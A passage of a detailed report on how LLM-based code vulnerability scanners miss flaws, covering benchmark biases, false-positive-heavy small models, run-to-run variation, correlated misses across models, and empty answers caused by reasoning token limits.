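The choice of bugs also favours the models, because AISLE's own system, which relies on language models, had already found every CVE in the set. Flaws that no language model can find are therefore left out and can't count as misses. On the other hand, people had reviewed and tested projects like OpenSSL and curl for many years before AISLE found these bugs, so the bugs are probably harder to find than the average flaw in a company's private code. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

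All the researchers worked for AISLE or had ties to it, and they ask readers to treat the result as a vendor's benchmark. Nobody has checked the judge's verdicts by hand. The judge is an OpenAI model, as are five of the ten models it judged, and it may favour reports written in the style of OpenAI models. The CVEs are public, so they may have been in some models' training data.

HoF-Bench can't measure false alarms, so Simecek and colleagues report the review load instead. After merging duplicates, they counted 3.4 findings for every rediscovered CVE without the briefing and 4.1 with it. A reviewer could handle that many, but these findings come only from files with a real flaw, and most files in a project have none. In clearbluejar's scan of a whole FreeBSD subsystem, nearly every finding that passed review was a false alarm.

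### Perfect recall from flagging everything

High recall is of little use if a model also flags most of the safe code, as some small models do. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) at China Telecom's research institute tested two models of about 8 billion parameters each on the OWASP Benchmark. The benchmark has 2,740 Java test cases, 1,325 of which are safe.

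Llama 3.1 8B found every vulnerable case, but it also flagged all but 8 of the 1,325 safe ones (99.4%). Qwen3-8B found 83% of the vulnerable cases and flagged 76.3% of the safe ones. Llama's OWASP score is about 0.01 and Qwen's about 0.07, so both did little better than guessing.

Many papers rank models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but a model can score well on F1 by flagging almost everything. Llama did so and scored 68%, while Qwen scored 65%. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 70,700 C and C++ examples, it flagged every Java case without a vulnerability, yet its F1 barely changed.

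Qwen also made opposite errors on different types of flaw. For command injection, where a visitor's text ends up in a system command, it wrongly flagged every safe case. For insecurely configured cookies, it flagged no safe cases but found only 8% of the vulnerable ones. Although its overall recall is 83%, a clean report from this model would be almost no evidence that cookies are configured securely.

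Both models are older than most of those in HoF-Bench, and the prompt required a verdict without reasoning, which may have hurt their performance. A model can't do well on HoF-Bench by flagging everything, because a finding must name the right cause and each pass is limited to five findings. So the 68% there is better evidence of ability than Llama's 100% here.

More elaborate systems can have the same problem. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents examine the code, and a vote from any one of them is enough to flag it. It reached 82.7% recall and 48.8% precision on a set of Python code. The paper defends favoring recall as a deliberate choice, on the grounds that a missed flaw is worse than an unnecessary review. But on a set that pairs each vulnerable function with its fixed version, flagging everything would give 100% recall and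 50% precision.

### Several bugs in one file

Models can also stop too early. For *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues built 20,000 files in Python, C, C++ and JavaScript, each with zero, one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities, and gave them to five models. Precision stayed near 100%, so nearly all the vulnerabilities the models reported were real, but recall fell sharply as the number of bugs per file rose.

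Mistral Small 3.2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, gave a complete and correct list of bugs for 95.8% of JavaScript files with one bug, but only 5.2% of those with nine. Every model scored below 10% on files with nine bugs, in every language.

An earlier paper on the same effect, *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), gives recall at each step for Qwen2.5-32B on C files. Multiplying recall by the number of bugs per file gives the average number the model found in each file.

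| Bugs in the file | Recall | Bugs found per file, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 21% | 1.1 |
| 9 | 15% | 1.3 |

The model reported about one bug per file, almost regardless of how many the file contained. A developer who fixes the one reported flaw in a file with nine and assumes the list was complete will leave eight unfixed. Scanning the file again after each fix should help, although neither paper tested that.

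The files contain a controlled number of planted bugs, and real files with nine separate vulnerabilities must be rare. Gupta and colleagues also found that some of their groups of files had too many bugs of the same type, which inflated the scores. Both problems affect the exact figures more than the direction of the effect, which was the same for all five models.

### Small models trained for the job

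General-purpose small models may be the wrong tool, and two groups have trained tiny ones specifically for this work.

In July 2026 Cisco, which makes networking and security products, announced Antares, a family of models with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Cisco funded the work, trained the models, built the benchmark and ran the comparison. According to the technical report, *Antares* (2026), the model receives the name and general description of a type of weakness, explores a project through a restricted terminal, and names the files it judges vulnerable. The model card for *antares-350m*, published by Cisco's Foundation AI group (fdtn-ai), gives results on 500 tasks from 290 real projects, with a limit of 15 commands per task.

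| Model | Share of vulnerable files named (recall) | Share of named files that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Antares-1B | 22.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 22.1% | 31.0% |
| Antares-3B | 22.1% | 30.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.6% | 22.6% |
| Antares-350M | 17.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 3.8% |

A model with 1 billion parameters matched GPT-5.5 on recall, but both missed more than three quarters of the vulnerable files. Both had also been told what type of flaw to look for, which isn't known in advance in an ordinary scan. The limit of 15 commands probably lowers the scores of large models more, because they can make use of a longer search. According to the model card, Antares-350M does much worse on large projects and on flaws that have no distinctive text to search for, such as wrong permissions or memory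 leaks.

The card also scores a task as zero if the model gives no valid list of files. GPT-5 scored half as high as GPT-5 mini, which is odd, and the scores don't show whether GPT-5 searched and failed, ran out of commands or declined the task.

In the other project, *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to score how likely each function is to be vulnerable. They compared a group of five such models with Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe AI that does the same job, on 7,270 functions, 322 of them vulnerable. The paper names no funder.

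| Alerts allowed | Found by Cyber-JEV | Found by Jev |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on at most 1% of sound functions | 33 of 322 | 7 of 322 |
| False alarms on at most 5% of sound functions | 97 of 322 | 46 of 322 |
| 4,031 alerts in total | 306 of 322 | 283 of 322 |

In the last row, Cyber-JEV misses only 16 vulnerabilities and Jev misses 39, but someone has to review 4,031 functions, 55% of the code in the test, to get those results. At a level of false alarms that a busy team might accept, the better system misses about 90% of the vulnerable functions.

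Zhao and colleagues also checked 271 pairs of functions from before and after a real fix. Cyber-JEV gave the vulnerable version the higher score in 47.6% of them, slightly below chance. Ranking functions by length alone separated vulnerable code from sound code better than the untrained Qwen model did. The researchers treat the score as a way to decide what to review first, and their results don't support using it for more than that.

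### Open models on whole applications

Security consultants need a model to explain what it finds, which neither of those models does, and many of their clients won't let source code leave the building. In *Beyond Fable*, Karsten Nohl used Qwen 3.6 35B on a laptop to scan two real applications, a finance dashboard and a voting site. Nohl is an executive at the security group Allurity, and the article appeared on the site of the consultancy SRLabs, so this is a security firm's test of its own method.

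The model produced 49 findings on the dashboard, compared with 43 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 49 for GLM-5. On the voting site it produced 34, compared with 26 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19 for GLM-5. A larger cloud model had first split the review into small steps for it, using file names and similar information but not the code.

These are counts of findings, and Nohl warns that "finding count parity is not capability parity". Nobody knew how many vulnerabilities the two applications contained, so the test can't measure recall. The overlap between models gives some indication of how much each one missed. Across both applications, four models reported 53 categories of flaw, and only two categories appeared in all four models' results. One of the four ran on only the dashboard, which lowers the overlap somewhat.

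Semgrep's benchmark has an answer key. It uses real open-source applications and tests for one type of flaw, insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which an application returns a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. A scanner has to notice that the check is missing, because no single line of code is dangerous. *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), published by Semgrep in June, reported that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model given only a prompt and a simple harness, reached an F1 of 39%. Claude Code reached between 28% and 37%, depending on the model behind it. Semgrep's own product scored highest, with 53% and 61%, in a test that Semgrep ran and published itself.

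GLM 5.2 is open but not small, since it uses about 40 billion parameters per token. When Semgrep repeated the benchmark in August, GLM 5.2 scored 26.8%, lower than in June. Semgrep had warned that the June result came from one task, one dataset and one run, and in August it noted that results for this type of flaw vary from run to run.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.8% | 74.1% |
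| GPT-5.6 luna | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.3% | 68.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6 luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash were the two best models on HoF-Bench, where they found 68% and 65% of the CVEs. Here they found 34.5% and 6.7% of the flaws. Likely reasons for the drop are that HoF-Bench gave the models the right files and four attempts. The type of flaw can't fully explain it, because HoF-Bench has plenty of authorization flaws and the models did well on the ones in web code. Nearly every flaw DeepSeek V4 Flash reported was real, but it missed 14 out of 15, so a team that judged it only by the quality of its reports would overrate it.

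### The distance to the frontier

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field up to November 2026 for the US standards agency NIST and two universities. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models reached the scores of the best closed models about 8 months later. On real software, the gap was about 10 months for systems whose reports are mostly correct and about 14 months for systems whose reports are as reliable as an expert's. These are upper bounds because they are measured up to the first documented use, which can come well after a model is able to do the work.

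Other estimates of the gap are shorter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts it at 4 to 7 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as similar in cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, released that February.

These figures are all for the strongest open models, which need far more hardware than a laptop, so they don't show how far a small model trails. They are also of little use for estimating how many vulnerabilities a model misses. Lbath and colleagues rated systems by the share of their reports that prove correct, partly because nobody knows which vulnerabilities a system has missed in real software. By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Flash would do very well on Semgrep's benchmark, however many vulnerabilities it missed.

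A University of Illinois benchmark gives more evidence on the vulnerabilities that models fail to report. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on twelve components from the core of Windows. The components were compiled into machine code, so the results don't carry over directly to tools that scan source code. OpenAI supported the work with a grant, and its GPT-6 Sol both ranked first and served as the judge, although Claude Opus 5 agreed with nearly all of its verdicts in a check on cases with known answers.

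| Model | Different bugs found | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 19 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 15 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 (open) | 13 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | $23 |

The two cheap models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, had the lowest cost per bug, but a bigger budget wouldn't have closed the gap. In the last third of their budgets, GPT-6 Sol found 43 more bugs, DeepSeek found two and Luna found none. Over the next nine months, Microsoft fixed 228 flaws that were present in the tested version, which gave the researchers a partial answer key. Together, the seven models found bugs matching 58 of those fixes.

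The researchers could also see which functions each model opened. Together, the models reported bugs in 154 functions. GLM 5.3 opened 113 of these and reported a bug in 13. GPT-6 Luna opened 73 and reported a bug in 4. Even Claude Opus 5 opened 90 and reported a bug in only 52. In one case, all six other models looked at a faulty function early in their runs, but only GLM 5.3 reported the bug in it, much later.

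Misjudgement doesn't account for all of the missing reports. A report counted only if it included a program that crashed Windows, so a model that identified a possible bug but couldn't trigger it had nothing to submit. Kim and colleagues also ran each model only once on each component.

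## Why one scan finds a bug and the next misses it

Run-to-run variation is the difference in results between passes that use the same code, model, prompt and harness. On HoF-Bench, most of the CVEs that models found appeared in only some of the four passes. Some of the bugs that models missed in the single-run Windows test might likewise have turned up on a second try.

A clean report describes only one pass. If a model spots a certain flaw in two passes out of five, the reports from the other three omit it, so on this flaw they look the same as reports from a model that could never spot it.

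### How identical scans come to differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the more likely tokens. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token, so the same input should always produce the same output.

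*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated runs of one prompt gave different outputs even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Part of the cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and chips that do thousands of additions in parallel don't always keep the same order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

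A model might write that a length "is checked" in one scan and "is not checked" in the next. Stronger models vary too. Tenable, a security vendor that sells scanning products, reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that finding counts and severity ratings differed by as much as 30% between runs when it repeatedly gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview the same prompts.

### Ten scans of the same library

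In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) describe a scanner they built that turns fixes for past CVEs into rules. The rules pick out suspicious places in a program, and a model then judges each one. The researchers scanned one old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with GPT-5 mini. The model received the same 8,115 places every time, so only its verdicts could vary.

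Each of the ten runs produced between 125 and 147 findings, but the findings varied from run to run. Together, the runs produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

| Runs combined | Different findings, on average | Share of all 243 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 55% |
| 2 | 166 | 68% |
| 3 | 184 | 76% |
| 5 | 208 | 86% |
| 10 | 243 | 100% |

From the number of findings that turned up only rarely, Wu and colleagues estimate that endless repetition would have reached about 302.

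In the Berlin study of WordPress plugins, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, a model's overall detection rate also stayed the same while its individual results changed. Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, detected the known flaw in 35% of its attempts in each of three rounds, but it gave the same result in all three rounds for only half of the combinations of plugin and prompt.

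In the IBM scans, missing answers explain almost none of the variation. In 1,087 cases, a run missed a finding that other runs reported, and in 97.6% of those cases the model had examined the code location and classified it as a false positive. The model gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 93.1% of locations, so the disagreement is concentrated in a few borderline ones. The scanner sent the locations to the model in 1,345 batches, and nearly all the changes in verdict occurred in 153 of them, where verdicts tended to change together. The model seems to interpret a piece of code one way in a given run, and several verdicts then follow from that interpretation.

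Of the findings that rested on more than one judgement within a run, 73% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% of those that rested on a single judgement. The number of judgements behind a finding therefore gives a user some idea of how likely it is to recur, without running another scan.

Nobody checked whether the 243 findings were real, so these figures measure the model's consistency, not its recall. They also come from one library and one harness. When Wu and colleagues repeated the exercise with OpenAI's Codex security harness, which doesn't give the model fixed places to judge, the runs overlapped much less.

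### Fifty bugs chosen because detection varied

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, estimates what it takes to make such scans reliable. In the paper, "silent failures" are clean reports that another pass would contradict, whereas elsewhere in this subject the term refers to failed scans that a harness records as clean.

In one study, 50 models scanned for each of 50 public CVEs ten times, for a total of 25,000 trials. The model with the best single pass would find 26.7 of the 50 on average. Reaching at least an 80% probability of finding 45 or more cost $41 by repeating the strongest model, but under $1 with a portfolio of cheap models.

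The 50 CVEs include only flaws whose detection varied. This deliberate choice makes sense for studying variation, but it distorts both the single-pass score and the prices. Leaving out bugs that models always find lowers the score, and leaving out bugs that they never find raises it, so 26.7 of 50 isn't an estimate of recall on ordinary code. The selection affects the prices even more. If no model could have found six of the 50 bugs, the target would have been impossible to meet at any price.

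HoF-Bench is a useful comparison because its bugs weren't chosen for variability. On that benchmark, even 40 passes spread over all ten models reached only 88%, just short of the 90% that the ICML portfolio reached for less than a dollar. Mixing cheap models saved about half the cost on HoF-Bench, compared with 97% for the ICML portfolio. The HoF-Bench saving was measured against another cheap-tier model, though, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

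### The arithmetic of repeated passes

If a model has a 40% chance of finding a bug in each pass, and the passes are independent (the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next), then each pass has a 60% chance of missing the bug. The chance that four passes all miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 13.0%.

This assumes that every bug has the same 40% chance of being found. An average of 40% can also describe a model that finds half the bugs 80% of the time and the other half never. Four passes by that model would miss a randomly chosen bug about 50% of the time, because repeated passes don't help with the half it never finds. A single pass would find about 40 bugs out of 100 in either case, so it can't distinguish the two.

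Real models are presumably somewhere in between. A beta-binomial model describes this by letting the chance vary from case to case according to a beta distribution with two parameters, α and β. The average chance is α ÷ (α + β). The sum α + β is the concentration, and the larger it is, the more tightly the chances cluster around the average.

With an average detection rate of 40% and a concentration of 6.8, α is 2.72 and β is 4.08. The first pass misses with probability 4.08 ÷ 6.8, which is 60% as before. Each miss adds 1 to β, because it is evidence that the bug is one of the harder ones. The probability of another miss is therefore 5.08 ÷ 7.8, or 65.1%, on the second pass, 6.08 ÷ 8.8, or 69.1%, on the third, and 7.08 ÷ 9.8, or 72.2%, on the fourth. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 19.5% chance that every pass misses the bug.

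| Passes | All miss, if every bug has a 40% chance | All miss, if the chance varies around 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 27.0% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 4.8% |

After one scan misses a bug, the chance that the same model reports it on the next scan drops only from 40% to 35%. After four misses, the chance is still 25%.

The 6.8 comes from *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, which fitted a model of this family and reports "κ ≈ 6.8". The abstract doesn't define κ. The symbol usually means concentration, but if it were instead the factor by which results vary more than they would with independent passes, the clustering would be far stronger, and all four passes would miss the bug together about 44% of the time. The 40% is an invented round number, and the table illustrates the mechanism rather than reporting a result from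 the paper.

The paper's full model uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the pattern of right answers. Here the CVEs are the questions and the language models are the students. The fit has three dimensions, so a language model can be good at one kind of bug and poor at another.

HoF-Bench's published averages allow a rough check on real bugs. A single pass found about 34 of the 95 CVEs. If every CVE had been equally likely to be found and passes had been independent, four passes would have found about 79. If the chance had varied between CVEs with a concentration of 6.8, they would have found about 72. The actual average was about 50, and Simecek and colleagues report that the three extra passes added only 12 to 20 CVEs per model. Misses clustered on the same CVEs much more than in the illustration,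 as one would expect from a benchmark that kept the bugs its models could never find.

### Snyk's five repeats

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model reports the same things each time it scans a project. The test ran each of five configurations of Claude models, none of them small, five times on each of ten small JavaScript projects. It did the same with Snyk Code, the company's rule-based scanner, for a total of 300 scans, 250 of them by models.

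The reference list is the 44 findings that Snyk Code reports on these projects. When a Claude configuration found something on the list, it usually did so every time, and 134 of 158 such findings appeared in all five repeats. Findings outside the list were much less consistent. Of those 161, 80 appeared in only one repeat and 22 in all five.

Snyk sells the scanner that produced the list, and the researchers conclude that customers should combine language models with this sort of tool. They acknowledge that the comparison is circular. Snyk Code's perfect score shows only that its findings were the same in all five scans, and the list can't show which of the other 161 findings were real. In one of their examples, all 25 model scans falsely reported an SQL injection in a helper function that prints the command but never runs it. In another, all 25 reported an SQL injection that was probably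 real and that Snyk Code had missed. The scoring counted both as findings outside the list. Snyk (2026) plans to use an independent answer key in a later version.

The counting method may also partly explain why some findings were steadier than others. A finding matched the list if it named the right type of flaw, regardless of file or line. An extra finding counted as a repeat only if the type, file and line were all the same. If a model reported the same extra problem two lines lower on the second scan, that would have counted as two one-off findings.

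The paper's headline leaves out the misses, but they can be calculated from its figures. Five configurations and 44 listed findings give 220 cases. The model succeeded in all five repeats in 134 cases, in some repeats in 24, and in none in 62. Most of the misses in this data were therefore stable, and repeating the scan could have helped with only the 24. On the largest project, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting got the same score on every pass and missed all the listed path traversal flaws, which let a visitor trick a program into opening the wrong file. Many of the other stable misses were minor, such as missing limits on resource use, and a reviewer might reasonably leave them out of a report.

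### Correlated and uncorrelated misses

If two scans have uncorrelated misses, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other will miss too, and combining them quickly reduces the number of missed bugs, as in the 13.0% calculation. The second scan adds little when misses are correlated, because both scans tend to fail on the same bugs. Repeated passes by one model share that model's gaps in understanding, so a different model should in principle give a better second opinion than the same one again.

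A comparison by Echo seems to support this strongly. Echo is a company that works on the security of the software supply chain, the outside components from which other programs are built (Help Net Security, *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*). Mitchell (2026) reported the results in November in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*. Echo scanned three widely used open-source projects with Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3, using the same harness for each. Removing duplicates, false positives and the like reduced 446 findings to 121 distinct issues. Only one issue appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two, and the other 100 appeared in just one.

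Echo says that finding bugs is only the start and that companies need help validating and fixing them, a message that suits its business. Its list includes only what the three models reported, so we can't tell from it how many issues all three missed. The very small overlap between their reports suggests there were many. A standard extrapolation like the one Wu and colleagues used would put the total number of issues near 290, though three scans are little data for such an estimate.

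Mitchell doesn't say how many times each model scanned the code. If each scanned it only once, some of their disagreement is variation that would also appear between two scans by the same model. In the IBM study, one run of GPT-5 mini covered 78% of the findings from GPT-5.5, a much more expensive model, while two runs of GPT-5 mini overlapped by 79%. Switching models changed the results about as much as rerunning the same one. But that scanner used rules to choose where to look, which leaves models less room to differ than in an open-ended search like Echo's.

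*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) is a larger study that separates the two effects better. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on about 150 files of a real product, whose flaws were not public at the time. Depending on the model, a single run found on average 68% to 91% of the flaws that the same combination found across both runs. All the runs together turned up 265 separate confirmed security flaws. The best combination, built on the open-weight GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%) in its two runs. Thirty-eight flaws turned up with only one model.

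In this test, a second pass by the same model found a modest number of additional flaws, while the other models found another 105 that the best one had missed. Some of the variation between runs isn't chance, because a few models ran with different settings or through a different provider the second time. Far fewer flaws were found by only one combination than in Echo's test, which is unsurprising given that this test had 24 combinations instead of three.

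AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* emphasizes the opposite effect. It argues that when everyone queries the same few public models, their discoveries become correlated, so a flaw that one user finds with a generic prompt is available to all of them. This is compatible with Echo's result. Any user of GPT-5 mini would get findings like the 56 it made in every IBM run, while an unsteady finding may reach one user and not the next. Unsteady findings are harder for defenders to deal with, because an attacker needs only one lucky scan to find the bug.

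### Bugs that no pass finds

The Berlin researchers advise running a scan several times, since a single pass may not be enough, but repetition didn't help with one of the plugins they tested. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, four WordPress plugins with one known flaw each, and had every model try each of five prompts three times on each plugin. No model found the flaw in the Responsive Lightbox plugin in 90 attempts, even though the prompt named the correct type of vulnerability in 36 of them.

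The researchers first suspected a problem with their setup, but when they tested the plugin again, the flaw was still there. The code makes a visitor's text safe, then alters it in a way that undoes the protection. When the reasoning logs showed models examining this code, the models had noticed the protective step and concluded that the text was harmless. The flaw also needs an option that is off by default, which may have led some models to skip the code. Because the mistake is a natural one, the same model will probably repeat it on the next scan, and other models will probably make it too.

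A model can give consistent results and still miss flaws. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the study, with the same result in all three rounds for 95% of the combinations, but it also had the most combinations in which it never found the flaw.

It takes many misses to tell a bug that a model can't find from one it finds occasionally. When the security firm Vidoc tried to reproduce Mythos Preview's discoveries (*We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*), Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Three runs are too few to establish a fixed difference between the models, because a model with a 40% chance of success would still fail three times in a row 22% of the time. Ninety failures are much harder to attribute to luck, even though attempts by the same model aren't independent.

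Scans miss other bugs because the model never receives the relevant code. The Pillow version that Wu and colleagues scanned contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, so they could check the results against a known list. GPT-5 mini received only five of the 21. A typical run reported one of those five, and all ten runs together reported four. The scanner had dropped the other 16 before passing any code to the model, so more runs would not have found them. An automatic filter removed two, and the rules never selected the remaining 14, eight of them because the scanner had no rule for that type of weakness.

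## How a scan comes back empty

A harness can send the right code to the model and still get nothing usable back. When Semgrep tested five models on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, it labeled empty answers NULL instead of counting them as misses. The table counts the NULL answers from the run-by-run results, with eight runs per model in each test.

| Test | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen 3.6-plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
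|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, whole file | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FreeBSD, function only | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenBSD, whole file | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenBSD, function only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 160 runs came back empty, and eight of those were from DeepSeek R1, a quarter of that model's 32 runs. Semgrep's prose and tables disagree in places. The prose reports eight misses for Gemini on the whole OpenBSD file, but the table lists seven misses and one empty run. The summary row for DeepSeek on the FreeBSD function adds up to seven runs instead of eight, though the prose and tables agree that three of its runs there were empty.

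Semgrep defines NULL as "Empty / refused response", which covers both refusals and technical failures, and its post doesn't give a cause for any of the ten NULL results. DeepSeek R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, so it may have reached its token limit first. Code length can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek returned NULL as often on the single FreeBSD function as on the entire file.

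### When reasoning uses up the token limit

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it writes its answer. Many providers hide this text but count its tokens as output, and the caller's output limit usually covers both the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the model stops before it starts the answer.

Lifan's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*, contains a complete record of a call that came back empty. Lifan called o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on 19 September 2025 with a limit of 3,072 output tokens.

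| Field in the response | Value |
|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | 10,766 |
| Output tokens | 3,072 |
| Output tokens used for reasoning | 3,072 |
| Answer text | an empty string |
| Refusal | none |
| Finish reason | "length" |

The output and reasoning token counts are equal, so the model wrote none of its answer. The call succeeded without an error, and a harness that read only the answer text would have received an empty string with no hint of the cause. The finish reason, "length", means that the model hit a limit. When a model ends its answer by itself, the finish reason is "stop".

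Lifan had already raised the limit from 2,048 tokens and set the model's reasoning effort to low. Sending the same request again sometimes worked. At a dozen tokens per line of code, the median HoF-Bench task would be about as long as this prompt, so a scanner with this limit could easily have the same problem.

The behaviour is deliberate. OpenAI explains in its guide to reasoning models that a response can run out of tokens before producing any visible output, and that the customer still pays for the input and reasoning tokens. In the newer of OpenAI's two interfaces, such a response has the status "incomplete" and the reason "max_output_tokens". A response interrupted by a content filter has a different reason, so a harness that saves this field can distinguish the two. OpenAI says one response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens and recommends reserving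 at least 25,000 tokens at first, about eight times Lifan's limit.

Older models failed more visibly. In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a developer sent one request to two Google models with a limit of 100 tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which didn't reason first, returned the start of an essay, cut off mid-sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 99 tokens for thinking and returned an empty string. Both responses had the finish reason "MAX_TOKENS". A reader can see that the essay is unfinished, but the empty string looks as if the model had nothing to report.

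Higher reasoning effort makes the problem worse. *Responses API* (2026), another post on OpenAI's forum, describes calling GPT-5.2 Codex five times per setting with a prompt about a type of web vulnerability. At low effort, two of five answers were blank with a limit of 350 tokens and none with 400. At high effort, all ten answers at those two limits were blank. With a very short prompt, all five high-effort answers were blank even at 800 tokens.

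A sensible scanner would use much higher limits than these. But OpenAI's guide lists security and code review among the uses for its second-highest effort setting, so a team that follows this advice and keeps an old token limit will probably get more empty answers than before.

OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models through one interface, has an option to leave the reasoning out of the response, described in its *Reasoning Tokens* documentation. If a model then spends its whole limit on reasoning, the response contains no text, and only the finish reason and the token counts show what happened. OpenRouter recommends subtracting the reasoning tokens from the output tokens, as in Lifan's case. In its example, a request with a limit of 300 tokens returns 302 output tokens, 301 of them for reasoning, which leaves one token of visible answer.

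### How often small and open models run out

The open-weight models that teams run for cheap scanning have the same problem. A developer reported in *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down* that the model, hosted by Groq, occasionally returned an empty completion with no error. The application wrote short personalised texts, and the failure was too irregular to reproduce on demand. Lowering the reasoning effort and raising the token limit helped. The developer suspects that reasoning had used up the limit, which is plausible but unproven because the post doesn't include a finish reason.

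A controlled test gives this theory some support. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked 11 open models to read a prompt and return its structure as JSON, a text format that many scanners also use for findings. Each model got one try with a limit of 1,500 tokens and one with 8,000. Eight models, including GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, hit the smaller limit and returned invalid JSON, but returned valid JSON with the larger one. Two of the three that succeeded at both limits, Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 4 31B, did no visible reasoning.

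Sarkar chose the 1,500-token limit to provoke failures, so eight in 11 isn't a rate to expect in practice. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) describes an experiment that wasn't designed to fail, in which the researchers placed a large block of prepared material in front of each question. In 42 of 234 first attempts (17.9%), the model used its whole allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, the losses fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%, depending on the condition. The paper attributes the problem partly to longer or noisier prompts, which lead to longer reasoning. A scanner's prompt consists mostly of source code, so it tends to be long and noisy. But neither experiment involved scanning, and the share of empty answers in a real scan depends on the model, the limit and the code.

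Very small models can reason at length even when the prompt is trivial. Tobias (2025), in *Ai Foundry model GPT-5-nano returns Empty response from model*, sent the model a short greeting as a test through Microsoft's cloud service and got back more than 800 tokens of reasoning and an empty message. The smallest open models may never stop reasoning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which the reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, on a noticeable fraction of prompts, kept reasoning until they ran out of space. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably. The researchers suspect a gap in how the smallest models were trained but are not certain. They capped the reasoning of every such model at 32,000 tokens.

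### An answer in the wrong field

Servers that run reasoning models usually separate the reasoning from the answer. vLLM, open-source software that many teams use to run models on their own machines, returns them in two fields, "reasoning" and "content". The model writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning, and a parser in vLLM splits the text there. If the model never writes the marker, all of its output goes into the reasoning field and the content field is empty. A harness that reads only the content field will then find no answer, even if the model described a vulnerability in detail.

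In *Qwen3.5 only output reasoning and no content*, a vLLM user describes asking Qwen3.5-4B where baseball's 2020 World Series took place, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The response's content field had no value. Its reasoning field contained several pages in which the model proposed and rejected the same few stadiums, wrote that it was "stuck in a loop", and broke off after the word "Wait". The only reply, apparently from the forum's automated assistant, said the parser had failed to extract the final answer.

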